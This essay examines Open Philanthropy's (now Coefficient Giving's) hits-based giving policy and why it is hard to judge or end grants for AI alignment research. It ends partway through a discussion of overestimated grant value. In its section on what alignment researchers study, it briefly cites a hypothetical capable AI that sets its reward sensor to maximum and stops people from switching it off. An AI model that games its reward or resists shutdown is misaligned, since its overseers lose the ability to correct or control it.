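# Hits-based giving and the funding of AI alignment research with little evidence of progress

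## Open Philanthropy, alignment research and why progress is hard to see

Hits-based giving is the policy of funding work that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few very large successes will outweigh the failures. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, described the policy in an essay in April 2016. It has long been a leading funder of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and it funded speculative alignment work for years with little evidence that the work was succeeding. Accepting failure gives a funder a reason to start such grants, but it is less clear whether it also gives a reason to end one, in good part because progress in this research is hard to see.

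### The funder and its names

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. GiveWell uses measured results to recommend charities, such as those that hand out antimalarial bednets or vitamin A supplements. In 2011 it partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple intend to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes, and the partnership, which began as GiveWell Labs, looked for ways to spend it beyond GiveWell's list of charities.

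Karnofsky (2014) announced GiveWell Labs' new name, the Open Philanthropy Project. The project became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It dropped the word "Project" around December 2019, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use their money and careers to do the most good. It is now called Coefficient Giving, a name that reflects its aim of advising many donors. It dates its serious work for donors other than Good Ventures to 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In the early years, then, the AI grants depended on a small staff and one pair of donors.

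### The first AI grant

Open Philanthropy named risks from AI a priority in March 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) argues that machines able to do most human cognitive work might plausibly arrive this century, that they could do enormous harm through misuse or accident, and that hardly anyone was preparing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few groups working on the problem, each had a budget of roughly $1 million a year. GiveWell's staff wrote that it seemed hard to know in advance whether research would reduce the danger, though they and their main advisers found it intuitively plausible that success on some of the proposed problems would help.

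The first opportunity came through the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation in Boston. After it held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. It invited proposals for about $6 million of that, and applicants asked for nearly $100 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a program officer read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that good proposals would go unfunded. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and the institute funded 37 projects, on subjects from learning human preferences by observing behaviour to keeping AI-driven weapons under human control. Part of the extra money helped with timing, because Musk's gift had to be paid out in equal parts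 over three years and would have been hard to spend in full if the institute funded any one-year or two-year projects.

The biggest risk Open Philanthropy listed was that the research would contribute nothing useful to AI safety, a risk it regarded as intrinsic to the field. Grantees would update the institute once a year. Open Philanthropy would discuss those updates and track publications and conference talks, but it did "not expect to be able to say with confidence" how far the projects were succeeding.

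Open Philanthropy made a larger commitment in May 2016, when Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* named the cause a major priority for the year. He estimated at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He judged causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether money can make a difference), and tractability had long been his main reservation about this one. He conceded that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants that year.

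### What alignment researchers study

Programmers often set a learning system's goal by giving it a number to maximise. DeepMind's Atari player, a program that learns video games, receives the game score as its "reward" and learns which controller moves raise it. This works well inside a game, but Karnofsky imagines a far more capable system that can reach the sensor reporting its reward. It could set the sensor to the maximum and stop anyone from switching it off. That would formally solve the problem its programmers set, but in a way nobody would want. Alignment researchers work on this gap between what people specify and what they mean. Some try to get a system to infer human values from human behaviour, and others to make it recognise when conditions have changed since its training, or to make its reasoning understandable to the people in charge of it. The research agendas of 2015, which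 set out the problems and methods each group planned to work on for several years, had little in common. MIRI's drew more on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning work did.

### Why progress was hard to see

The system in Karnofsky's example did not exist. He thought the risks did not apply to the AI of 2016, and that transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away. A small prototype would not have settled much, because the tampering might not appear until a system had become sophisticated and had seen a great deal of real-world data. It could look safe in testing and go wrong once people relied on it. Researchers therefore had nothing to test a fix on, and a good fix was hard to tell from a useless one. Large language models have since given alignment researchers real systems to experiment with, so this obstacle is smaller now than it was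 for the early grants.

Open Philanthropy had few experts to ask about results it could not test itself. Staff at the specialist institutes seldom had much experience of mainstream machine learning, and machine learning researchers had seldom thought about the risks. Karnofsky's team requested conversations with 35 researchers outside its existing circle and had held 25 by the time he wrote. Most did not seem to have spent significant time on the question, though most were broadly supportive.

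The experts who had thought hard about alignment tended to know one another and the funder. Open Philanthropy disclosed that one applicant for the 2015 grant was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser to the organisation. Five other applicants had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, where a staff member involved in the decision was a research associate. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. These ties do not show that the experts' judgments were wrong, but an outsider could not treat those judgments as independent, and the funder also had reason to discount them somewhat.

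Academic publishing normally provides a rough outside check, because other researchers review the work and choose whether to cite it. Much of the early alignment work never went through journals or conferences. Paul Christiano, for example, had described his approach, which Karnofsky counted among the promising ones, in a series of blog posts. Open Philanthropy described the Future of Life Institute's competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on the subject, which suggests there had been little of it before. Counting publications would therefore have captured much of the newly funded professors' work but very little of what some older groups did. A short publication list from one of those groups might mean that it had found nothing, or just that it didn't write for journals.

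The hardest problem to solve was the lack of an agreed test. Teams with rival methods for learning Atari games can compare scores, but nobody had a comparable measure of whether a proposed safeguard would hold in a machine much more capable than any yet built. Researchers also disagreed about how serious the accident risk was. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter, and it held its own preferences "with low confidence".

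One response, from Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI, was to grow the field and measure that growth. In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, he admitted that field growth might not be the right strategy but said that it at least gave the funder something to track. Karnofsky had made the related point that even if the specific work proved useless, it could increase the number of capable people thinking about the problem. He was right to count this as a benefit, but it is weak evidence that the research is good, because the number of researchers rises when a funder pays for more of them, whatever the quality of their ideas.

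In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy's animal welfare grantees had won cage-free pledges that would cover more than 250 million hens a year once companies carried them out, and that a criminal justice grantee expected a new Illinois law to cut the state's prison population by about 3,000. By contrast, he wrote that AI, like biosecurity, had no tangible impact to point to yet. He also called AI a "very long-time-horizon cause", which meant that nobody should expect results soon.

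### From application to renewal

A grant usually starts with the funder. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the current routine. A staff member called the grant investigator identifies a promising person or group, has a first conversation and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation follows, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what the group wants to do, what could go wrong, and what it would do with larger or smaller sums. Managers then decide, and an outside funding partner does the legal checks. Over 99.5% of the grants that managers approve are eventually paid.

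That decision depends heavily on personal judgment. Helen Toner, who managed the process in its early years, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that a grant needed neither a strong track record nor a demonstrable evidence base. Under a later rule, senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to 40% more, they only had to find it easy to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% could go ahead without meeting either condition.

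For AI governance, a neighbouring field, the funder's *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, gives a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years. The money can be a project grant, which pays for a specified piece of work such as a dataset or a series of experiments, or general support, which goes to an organisation as a whole and isn't tied to a project or deliverable. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, praises general support as money that a grantee can use "in more or less any way". General support suits exploratory research because a group can drop a bad idea without asking permission. But it also removes a sign of failure, because the group hasn't promised anything as definite as a dataset that it could visibly fail to deliver.

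Coefficient Giving by default requires no formal written reports while a grant runs, but the investigator commonly checks in every six months. As the end date approaches, the investigator considers a renewal (a further grant to the same grantee when an earlier one ends or runs low), this time looking mostly at progress. For a renewal in the farm animal programme, the grantee submits a two-year budget, its goals, and a list of its main accomplishments with evidence, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*.

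Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, describes a grant with a clear outcome. Open Philanthropy had funded a programme to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. Only 58 went, and the funder declined to renew the grant, largely because American farms were less interested than it expected and the visa process was more bureaucratic. But most grantees in policy, advocacy and field-building neither clearly succeeded nor clearly failed within the life of one grant, which Davis thought was partly inherent in hits-based giving. She argued that if a grant with a 50% chance of working doesn't work, the funder need not think differently about how to give.

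Her argument rests on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose a $1 million grant to a research group has a 5% chance of doing $100 million worth of good and a 95% chance of doing none. Its expected value is

0.05 × $100 million + 0.95 × $0 = $5 million,

or $5 of good per dollar. Another grant of the same size is certain to do $3 million of good, or $3 per dollar. The research grant is the better choice on these numbers, even though it will fail nineteen times out of twenty.

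A funder also needs a funding bar, the lowest expected good per dollar at which it will make a grant. The bar reflects what the money could do elsewhere or later. If the bar is $4 of good per dollar, the research grant clears it with a 5% chance of success but not with a 3% chance. In global health, funders can put numbers on the bar, and GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving re-estimated GiveWell's threshold before renewing its support. For goals such as reducing the risk of global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving finds formal calculation for each grant less informative and relies more on ranking grants against one another and on qualitative comparison. That seems sensible, since nobody can look at a research group and tell whether its chance of success is 5% or 3%, but it means the whole case depends on a probability the funder never observes.

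A company that makes no profit eventually runs out of money and closes. Coefficient Giving points out that philanthropy has no such mechanism, and a research group can carry on for as long as somebody renews its grant. Suppose an investigator must decide whether to renew an alignment group's two-year general support grant, which ends in three months. The staff are able and have worked hard. They have produced some essays and a technical report, which two well-informed readers rate very differently, and no existing system could show which reader is right. The original case for the grant gave it a small chance of success and warned that results would take years, so it is unclear what the investigator could find that would justify refusing.

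## The 2016 case for accepting many failed grants

Open Philanthropy set out its policy of hits-based giving in an essay by Karnofsky, published on 4 April 2016. Karnofsky explained why the funder would support projects that GiveWell could never recommend. He wrote that it would consider work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails.

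### Two grants of $1 million

Karnofsky compared two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One would certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other had a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the risky grant is

0.10 × 5,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 500 deaths prevented,

the same as the safe one, so he counted the two as equally promising.

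A funder who accepts this example should be indifferent between the two grants. Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy as "unusually agnostic" about risk, since most other funders he had met felt strongly one way or the other. Indifference alone doesn't justify a policy of making many risky grants, so he also made the empirical claim that risky grants often have a higher expected value than safe ones, and gave three reasons to believe it.

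The example also treats the 10% chance as known. If the true chance is 2%, the risky grant prevents 100 deaths in expectation, a fifth as many as the safe one. Karnofsky conceded that it is often impossible to give a precise estimate or even a rough number. Deciding how far to correct an estimate that is probably too hopeful is a separate problem.

### History, freedom and venture capital

Karnofsky's first reason came from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries, which helped set off the Green Revolution, a rise in crop yields that many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a feminist heiress, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, according to Jonathan Eig's book *The Birth of the Pill*. American conservatives spent heavily on long-term legal projects without being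 able to predict their success, and the political scientist Steve Teles argues that these projects profoundly changed the legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, without considering whether the effects were good.

He returned to the first case in June 2017, at a GiveWell research event in San Francisco. If anyone had asked the Rockefeller Foundation to prove that its research would work, he said, "the proof would have been wrong." That is a fair argument against demanding proof before a grant, but a farming project is easier to learn from once it is under way than alignment research is. Plant breeders can weigh a harvest, clinical researchers can count pregnancies, and even a legal movement can count the judges who share its views, but the early alignment researchers had no comparable measure.

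His second reason was comparative advantage, the idea that philanthropists should do what they are better placed to do than other institutions. Governments and investors have more money, but philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. They can back an untested idea, wait decades for it to matter, and support work whose importance only a specialist would recognise. This seems right, though the same freedom makes it just as easy to persist with an unpopular idea that is wrong.

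The third reason was philanthropy's similarity to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes provide most of the returns. Karnofsky pointed to *Black Swan Farming*, a 2012 essay by the investor Paul Graham. At the 2017 event, Karnofsky described making ten bets, being "totally fine" with nine that achieve nothing, and relying on the tenth to make up for the rest. He thought this approach suited philanthropy even better than investing, because donors need no financial return.

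Open Philanthropy later noted ways in which philanthropy differs from investing. Investors agree that the goal is profit, whereas a charity's project can be an enormous success by one person's values and a minor one by another's. A grant to an outstanding leader can be a poor one if the cause is unimportant, even if the leader succeeds on his or her own terms. Investors also learn from bankruptcies which of their bets have failed, and they commonly pay in stages so that they can stop early. The comparison therefore supports Karnofsky's view of how outcomes are distributed, but a philanthropist who adopts that view doesn't get the feedback that investors do.

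### The footnote on survivorship bias

Studying only famous successes makes success look more likely than it is, because people rarely write books about philanthropists whose research programmes failed. Karnofsky addressed this problem, called survivorship bias, in a footnote. He accepted that it might affect his examples and that it was unclear how many failures lay behind each success. But he argued that the examples did not come from a huge space of possibilities, because all of these funders would probably have appeared, before their gifts, on fairly short lists of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues.

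This answers part of the objection. If ten prominent philanthropists cared about contraception and one of them paid for the pill, each had something like a one-in-ten chance of an enormous success, which is very good. But even if each issue had few prominent funders, Karnofsky could choose his cases from every issue that philanthropists had taken up in a century. If there were 100 issues with ten prominent funders each, his three examples came from a pool of 1,000.

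The footnote also counts funders, but someone running a new programme needs to know how likely a single grant is to succeed. A large foundation makes many grants, so it can have a good chance of at least one hit in its history even if each grant has a tiny chance. Karnofsky did not draw up the lists or count the failures, but at the 2017 event he said he "would be sure" that there were lots of failures for each success.

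He could give a better answer by pointing to the size of the successes. The safe grant in his example prevents a death for every $2,000. At that rate, saving the billion people credited to the Green Revolution would cost $2 trillion. If it really saved only a tenth of them, and the Rockefeller Foundation deserves 1% of the credit, that still leaves a million lives. Saving that many through safe grants would cost $2 billion, enough to fund 2,000 failed grants of $1 million each.

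The history supports the claim that one hit can make up for very many failures. It doesn't show how often a particular funder's grants will be hits, and the rate in agricultural research is poor evidence for the rate in alignment research. Karnofsky wrote, correctly, that a portfolio with one such success and many similar failures would probably perform very well, but a funder doesn't know in advance whether its portfolio contains one.

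### The principles Karnofsky dropped

He then listed principles he considered sound for many decisions but wrong for hits-based giving. He tested each principle by asking whether it was compatible with the best imaginable grants, and rejected it if it would systematically discourage the biggest hits.

"Hits-based Giving" (2016) argued against requiring strong evidence before funding a project. Good evidence usually takes sustained, well-funded work to produce, so a funder who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. Attempts to influence policy or science are also hard to test in a way that predicts results. The essay also argued against seeking a high probability of success, because a funder usually needs strong evidence to justify one.

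Karnofsky also declined to defer to experts, though he wanted to know what they thought. He thought it would be a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with Open Philanthropy, but when experts disagreed with one another, it had to be willing to side with some of them. Open Philanthropy also would not make great efforts to avoid controversy, since all of his historical examples of hits had involved some.

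He did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing, and he worried that staff would avoid grants that would be hard to explain publicly. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff make their case internally. Once the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas, other staff turned the internal document into a public one.

The most uncomfortable item on the list concerned conflicts of interest and closed circles of like-minded people. Program officers were often friends with the people best suited to be their advisers and grantees. Karnofsky lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and he wrote that if he excluded friends' advice he would lose some of the opinions he valued most. He proposed precautions such as disclosing ties to the decision-makers, seeking out the best counter-arguments and consulting staff who had no ties. Even with these precautions,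 he was prepared to recommend a grant that many of his friends strongly supported and that attracted little interest from anyone else. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with, so outsiders could no longer expect disclosures like the one it had made about the 2015 AI grant.

Karnofsky tests a principle by the hits a funder would miss by following it, but a principle can also screen out failures. Suppose 100 proposals include four hits and the funder can afford 40 of them. If it picks at random, it gets 1.6 hits on average. If it follows a principle that excludes 60 proposals, including one hit, it can fund the remaining 40 and get three hits.

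Whether to keep a principle therefore depends on how well it separates hits from failures. Karnofsky argues well against requiring strong evidence. As far as he could tell, most past hits had no strong evidence directly predicting success, so a strict rule would have excluded nearly all of them. His case for tolerating conflicts of interest is weaker. A good idea needn't come from a friend of the grantmaker, and he admitted that close ties greatly raise the risk of poor judgment. That risk mattered more in alignment research than in most fields, because so few knowledgeable outsiders could correct a mistake.

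### The principles he kept

Karnofsky asked whether any principled way remained to tell good giving from bad. He admitted that it was hard to say what leads to hits, but he offered some working principles, starting with the funder's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He also suggested considering the best and worst plausible cases, meaning how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals and how much damage it could do if it were misguided.

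Karnofsky wanted funders to rely on knowledge where evidence was lacking. They should understand a cause deeply or have a high-trust relationship with someone who does. Otherwise, he warned, they might end up with the exciting projects that other funders had turned down for good reasons. They should also know what other funders do, and be suspicious of any opportunity so conventional that someone else should already have funded it.

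He wanted few people to make the decisions, because he thought a compromise among many people with different views would usually be defensible but seldom extraordinary. At the time, he and Cari Tuna both had to approve every grant, and the long-term aim was to leave most choices to whoever knew the cause best. Similarly, he thought it better to support a strong leader with few or no conditions than to pay unremarkable people to carry out the funder's plan.

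In Karnofsky's ideal grant, a trusted staff member with deep knowledge of a field is very excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to Karnofsky at first, but the staff member has already thought about his objections.

Alignment research in 2016 fitted this description well. The stakes were enormous, few others were funding it, and some of the ideas sounded strange. It fitted less well on tractability, which Karnofsky had long doubted.

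### The missing rule for stopping

All of these principles concern the choice of a grant, and Karnofsky gave no rule for ending one. An investigator who applies them again at renewal will usually reach the same answer. The problem is as important as before, and the best plausible case is as good. The area is probably still neglected, particularly if the lack of results has put off other funders. The leader is still strong, and because the grant had few conditions, there are no broken promises to cite. The lack of success is no surprise either, since the funder expected nine in ten such grants to fail.

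A lower estimate of tractability or a loss of confidence in the people could change the answer, and both depend on judgment. In a follow-up to the essay, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that staff can seldom measure a grant's performance quickly or simply, so they have to assess its progress subjectively. It also distinguished giving based on agreement with a proposed project from giving based on trust in people. Trust is a reasonable ground for a first grant but a poor test at renewal, because a researcher can be able, honest and hard-working and still be pursuing an idea that will never work.

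Karnofsky preferred a world in which individuals pursue what excites them and the better ideas gain support as "value is demonstrated". A funder could turn that into a rule by withdrawing support when no value has appeared after an agreed time, but Karnofsky didn't propose this. Such a rule would also have been hard to apply to alignment research, where demonstrating value was the main difficulty.

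The funder's later guidance had the same emphasis. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) lists questions for program officers to consider beforehand about a grant's size and duration, its cost-effectiveness, their reservations, and their predictions of how it will turn out. The predictions could still be useful afterwards, provided somebody checks them and has decided what to do if they were wrong.

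Without a stopping rule, it is also hard to say that nine of ten bets have failed, because someone must first decide when each grant has failed. If the funder keeps renewing a grant because it might still succeed, the grant is never counted as a failure, though it keeps using money that could have funded an eleventh bet.

### Whether a funder can excuse any grant this way

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a funder could defend any grant if it expects most of them to fail and doesn't promise to explain them fully. He expected outsiders to see Open Philanthropy as overconfident and underinformed, and he accepted a real risk that they would be right. But he distinguished a "hits-based mentality" from arrogance by three kinds of conduct. A hits-based funder communicates its doubts rather than being certain it is right, works hard to understand the case against its ideas rather than jumping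 to conclusions, and treats people honestly, without deceiving or coercing them for the sake of its goals.

These are good standards, and critics can check some of them from outside. However, they describe the funder's behaviour and don't establish whether a particular grant was a good idea, so a modest, careful and honest funder could meet them while supporting the same unproductive group for fifteen years.

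A dispute over a biosecurity grant tested the rationale. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to Helena, an organisation with non-profit and for-profit arms. Open Philanthropy's *Helena Health Security Policy* explains the grant in two sentences, giving its amount, purpose (policy work related to health security) and programme. The following year a critic on the EA Forum asked how the funder had justified the grant, writing that Helena appeared to have no track record in health security, while other American groups did.

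The grant's investigator, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, replied publicly that they had made reference calls about Helena's claims, considered similar concerns, and found enough of a case for a "hits-based bet", especially as the funding bar was lower then. Contact with Helena had consisted of three phone calls and some email. One participant complained that the reply amounted to "I did due diligence". Others defended it, saying that the funder had never promised to justify each grant in public and was already more open than most foundations.

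Both sides had a point. Karnofsky's 2016 standard was that readers should be able to learn the main pros and cons of a decision, its key premises and the process behind it, and to see how they might come to agree or disagree with it. The two-sentence description of the Helena grant falls far short of that. But Open Philanthropy's attitude had changed well before it made the grant. Karnofsky wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, in February 2017, that his views on public discussion had changed a lot, and he acknowledged frustration with Open Philanthropy's approach to it.

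The most useful reply in the dispute came from a participant who accepted hits-based giving. They argued that the approach may excuse a group's lack of experience, but that the funder must still have specific reasons to think the grant could do a very large amount of good. Another participant suggested saying what the hit would be and why Helena had a chance of achieving it. This is no more than Karnofsky asked for when he told funders to consider the best plausible case, and it doesn't require evidence that success is likely.

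One defender of the grant guessed at such a reason, without inside information, and then withdrew the argument. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the grant would bring in $5 million of spending against global catastrophes that would not have happened otherwise. Then

0.10 × $5 million = $500,000,

which is what the grant cost. The number may well have been wrong, but it names an outcome, and somebody could check a few years later whether the money had arrived. An investigator who writes down a claim like this has something to consult when the grantee asks for more.

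About six months later, an observer returned to say that Helena's recent work had fully justified the grant. The observer added that a failure would have been at best weak evidence against a hits-based claim, whereas a success was strong evidence for it. This is correct for a single grant. If a careful grantmaker's choices succeed 10% of the time and a careless one's 2% of the time, one failure does little to tell them apart, because they fail 90% and 98% of the time respectively.

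Over 30 grants, the careful grantmaker has about a 4% chance of no success at all, and the careless one about a 55% chance. A funder can therefore blame bad luck for any single failure, but not for a long run of them. This check requires that somebody can tell whether a grant succeeded, so it works less well for alignment research than for most other causes.

*What is the role of public discussion*, an EA Forum post from about 2021, made a related argument about what outsiders could usefully discuss. It noted that GiveWell publishes the spreadsheets behind its recommendations, so anyone can dispute a number. Critics and supporters of charter cities (new cities with their own rules) had been arguing this way about the assumptions in a published estimate. For Open Philanthropy's more speculative causes, the writer couldn't tell how much evidence, or how large an expected benefit, a project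 needed to qualify.

The writer's example was Open Philanthropy's general support grant to Ought, a research organisation, made as part of its AI safety work. As the writer read it, the case for the grant rested on three points: AI safety is very important, a trusted adviser is excited, and the organisation seems to be in working order. The writer agreed with hits-based giving and was not attacking the grant. But an outsider could hardly contest any of these points, except perhaps by finding a different adviser who wasn't excited.

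One respondent to *What is the role of public discussion* suggested that critics could make some arguments without private information. They might point to a cause that had made little progress in three or five years, or to an organisation that had gone through several chief executives in two years and had little tangible output. The respondent thought such arguments were possible but very difficult to make about a whole cause. These arguments are still the closest thing in either dispute to a test for when to stop funding. But if the funder has said not to expect results soon, five years of little progress may be just what it predicted.

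During the Helena argument, somebody proposed that a panel of trusted outsiders sign a confidentiality agreement, read the private case for a disputed grant, and score from 1 to 7 how reasonable the decision was and how appropriate the level of secrecy was. The panel would publish only its average scores. This would take time and make sense only for a few grants, but it could show whether specific reasons existed without revealing them. The same panel could review a long-running grant before its third or fourth renewal, when the funder's own staff have the most reason to keep believing in it.

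### The rewritten page of November 2025

Coefficient Giving replaced the 2016 essay with a shorter page, *Hits-Based Giving*, dated 18 November 2025. The new page credits the older article as a source and keeps its example of the two $1 million grants. Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, listed the new page among explainers of concepts essential to the organisation's grantmaking, so Coefficient Giving had not abandoned the policy, though the details had changed a good deal.

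| Subject | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Open to work more than 90% likely to fail | Open to a high risk of failure, but sometimes prefers safer grants because its own estimates are more often too optimistic |
| Historical hits | Green Revolution, contraceptive pill, conservative legal movement | Green Revolution, contraceptive pill, polio vaccine |
| Survivorship bias | A footnote | No mention |
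| Evidence | No strong evidence base required | No conventional validation required, but clear goals and legible outputs |
| Experts and consensus | Informed by expert opinion without deferring to it | No consensus required |
| Grantees | Strong leaders with few strings | People and teams with strong track records |
| Conflicts of interest | Tolerated, with precautions | No mention |
| Written explanation | Full justification not expected, main reasoning shared | No mention |
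| Overconfidence | Admit doubts, study objections, act ethically | Forecast the odds, track the forecasts, apply a funding bar |

The most important change for ending a grant is the demand for clear goals and for outputs that an outsider can see and understand. Coefficient Giving also does not fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like, whereas in 2016 Karnofsky asked only for a plausible best case. If a grantee's outputs fall short of its goals, an investigator has a reason to refuse renewal, which the 2016 essay did not provide.

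Alignment research groups can meet the new condition more easily than it first appears. A group can clearly describe success, such as a method that stops a very capable system from tampering with its own reward, even if nobody will be able to test the method for years. It can also publish papers and datasets on schedule without getting any closer to that goal. Funders therefore have a fair reason to stop if a group produces no outputs, but a much weaker reason to continue if it does.

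Grant investigators now predict the odds that a grant will succeed and later check their predictions, which should improve their judgment over time. They can score a forecast that a group will publish a working demonstration by a certain date, but a forecast that the work has a 3% chance of preventing a disaster in the 2040s can't be scored before the next renewal.

Coefficient Giving also gives an example of responding to evidence. It was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for looser rules on building homes. When early activists turned out to be unexpectedly credible and influential, the funder "doubled down". The movement later won major changes to housing law in California and New York City. This was a sensible response to a promising start, but the page has no example of the funder withdrawing after poor early signs.

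The funder admits to failures. Its money for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population such as malarial mosquitoes, has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. After COVID-19, it supported advocacy for better pandemic preparedness, but most of the spending that advocates wanted never came through. In science, many funded projects finish without materially advancing their field, and others stall or are never completed.

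None of these failures is an AI grant, and none of the three successes is an AI safety grant. The successes are the housing movement, campaigns for better treatment of farm animals, and David Baker's protein-design laboratory, which used machine learning and helped earn him a Nobel Prize. By 2025 Coefficient Giving had been funding AI safety for ten years. It may have left those grants out because it is too early to judge them, or because naming a failure would embarrass a grantee. The page gives no reason, and readers cannot tell from it which early alignment grants, if any, the funder now regards as failures.

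## When rare successes pay for the failures, and when they do not

A funder that expects most of its grants to fail needs the few successes to do enough good to cover the cost of all of them. For a single grant, the condition is

p × V ÷ C > B,

where p is the probability of success, V is the value of a success, C is the cost of the grant and B is the funding bar. The research grant in the earlier example, which cost $1 million and had a 5% chance of doing $100 million of good, would break even against a $4 bar with a 4% chance.

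The probability should include only what the grant adds. If the group had a 2% chance of success without the money, perhaps because another donor would have stepped in, the grant adds three percentage points. That is $3 of good per dollar, so the funder should decline it. The funder should also subtract possible harm. If the original grant has a 2% chance of doing $60 million of harm to its field, its expected value drops from $5 million to $3.8 million, which is again too little.

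The condition also shows how big a hit has to be. If one in 20 grants of $1 million succeeds and the rest do nothing, the hit must do $80 million of good to bring the whole set up to the bar. If one in 100 succeeds, the hit must do $400 million of good.

Preventing a global catastrophe would be so valuable that the decision to fund alignment research depends almost entirely on the estimated probability of success. If that estimate is a guess that is 1,000 times too high, the grant looks 1,000 times better than it is. Years before he wrote about hits, Karnofsky rejected the argument that almost any chance of success is enough to justify such work. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he described numerous people who thought that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, because "any imaginable probability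 of success" would give them the highest expected value.

### How skewed the returns are

Venture capital provides the best measurements of how a few successes can pay for many failures. Investors often say that a third of the investments in a typical portfolio lose everything, a third return roughly what they cost, and a third earn most of the profit. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) compared this rule with a study by the investment firm Correlation Ventures of more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. Almost two thirds of the financings failed to return the money invested, and only about 4% returned more than ten times as much. The firm reran the data a few years later, and *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reported nearly the same proportions, despite a strong market.

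Academic figures for an earlier period are similar. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) studied startups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. According to a summary by Thought Economics, about 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% or so that returned more than five times the investment produced over half of the gross returns.

These figures support Karnofsky's relaxed attitude to failure, as does the investor Andrew Chen's comparison of funds in *Why startups are hard*. Funds that returned more than five times their money lost money on about the same share of their investments as funds that returned two or three times. The best funds had much larger winners, and the biggest companies produced 90% of their returns. Finding larger winners apparently mattered more than avoiding failures.

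But skewed returns don't guarantee good ones. If 4% of investments return exactly ten times their cost and the rest return nothing, the investor gets back 40 cents on the dollar. To break even, the winners have to be much larger, or the other investments have to return enough to make up the difference. Often neither happens. According to Fortune's *Most venture capital funds lose money* (2011), the median fund had not made a positive net return for its investors in any starting year since 1998, despite hits such as Google and YouTube. Those years were probably worse than usual because they included the collapse of the dot-com boom. Still, professional investors with their careers at stake made many bets on rare successes and typically lost money.

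Citations are also spread very unevenly across scientific papers, with a small minority receiving a large share and many receiving few or none. But a citation shows only that other researchers noticed or used a paper. If a field built a large literature on a false assumption, its citations would probably be just as uneven. Citation counts therefore can't show how often research solves the problem that a philanthropist is paying to solve.

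We have good reason to expect the returns from alignment research to be skewed too. If a method for controlling very capable AI worked, every developer could copy it cheaply, whereas a method that didn't work might be worth almost nothing. But venture figures show how often hits occur and how large they are, because investors eventually sell a company for a known price or write it off. Alignment funders have neither number. Suppose again that a hit does $100 million of good and a grant costs $1 million. If one grant in 25 is a hit, the portfolio returns $4 per dollar and just reaches the bar. If one in 2,500 is a hit, it returns four cents per dollar. Both distributions are heavily skewed, and a funder that has seen 20 failures can hardly tell which one it faces, because even if one grant in 25 is a hit, 20 grants will all fail 44% of the time.

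Kerr and colleagues describe the chance of success in startups as "unknowable until an investment is made", but a venture investor at least finds out afterwards whether the startup succeeded.

### Why the best-looking grants disappoint

Suppose a funder compares three projects that are all in fact worth nothing. Its estimates of their value contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 (a measure of the typical size of an error). No estimate is biased, since each is as likely to be too low as too high. But the funder will choose the project with the highest estimate, so on average it will expect a value of 0.85 from a project worth nothing.

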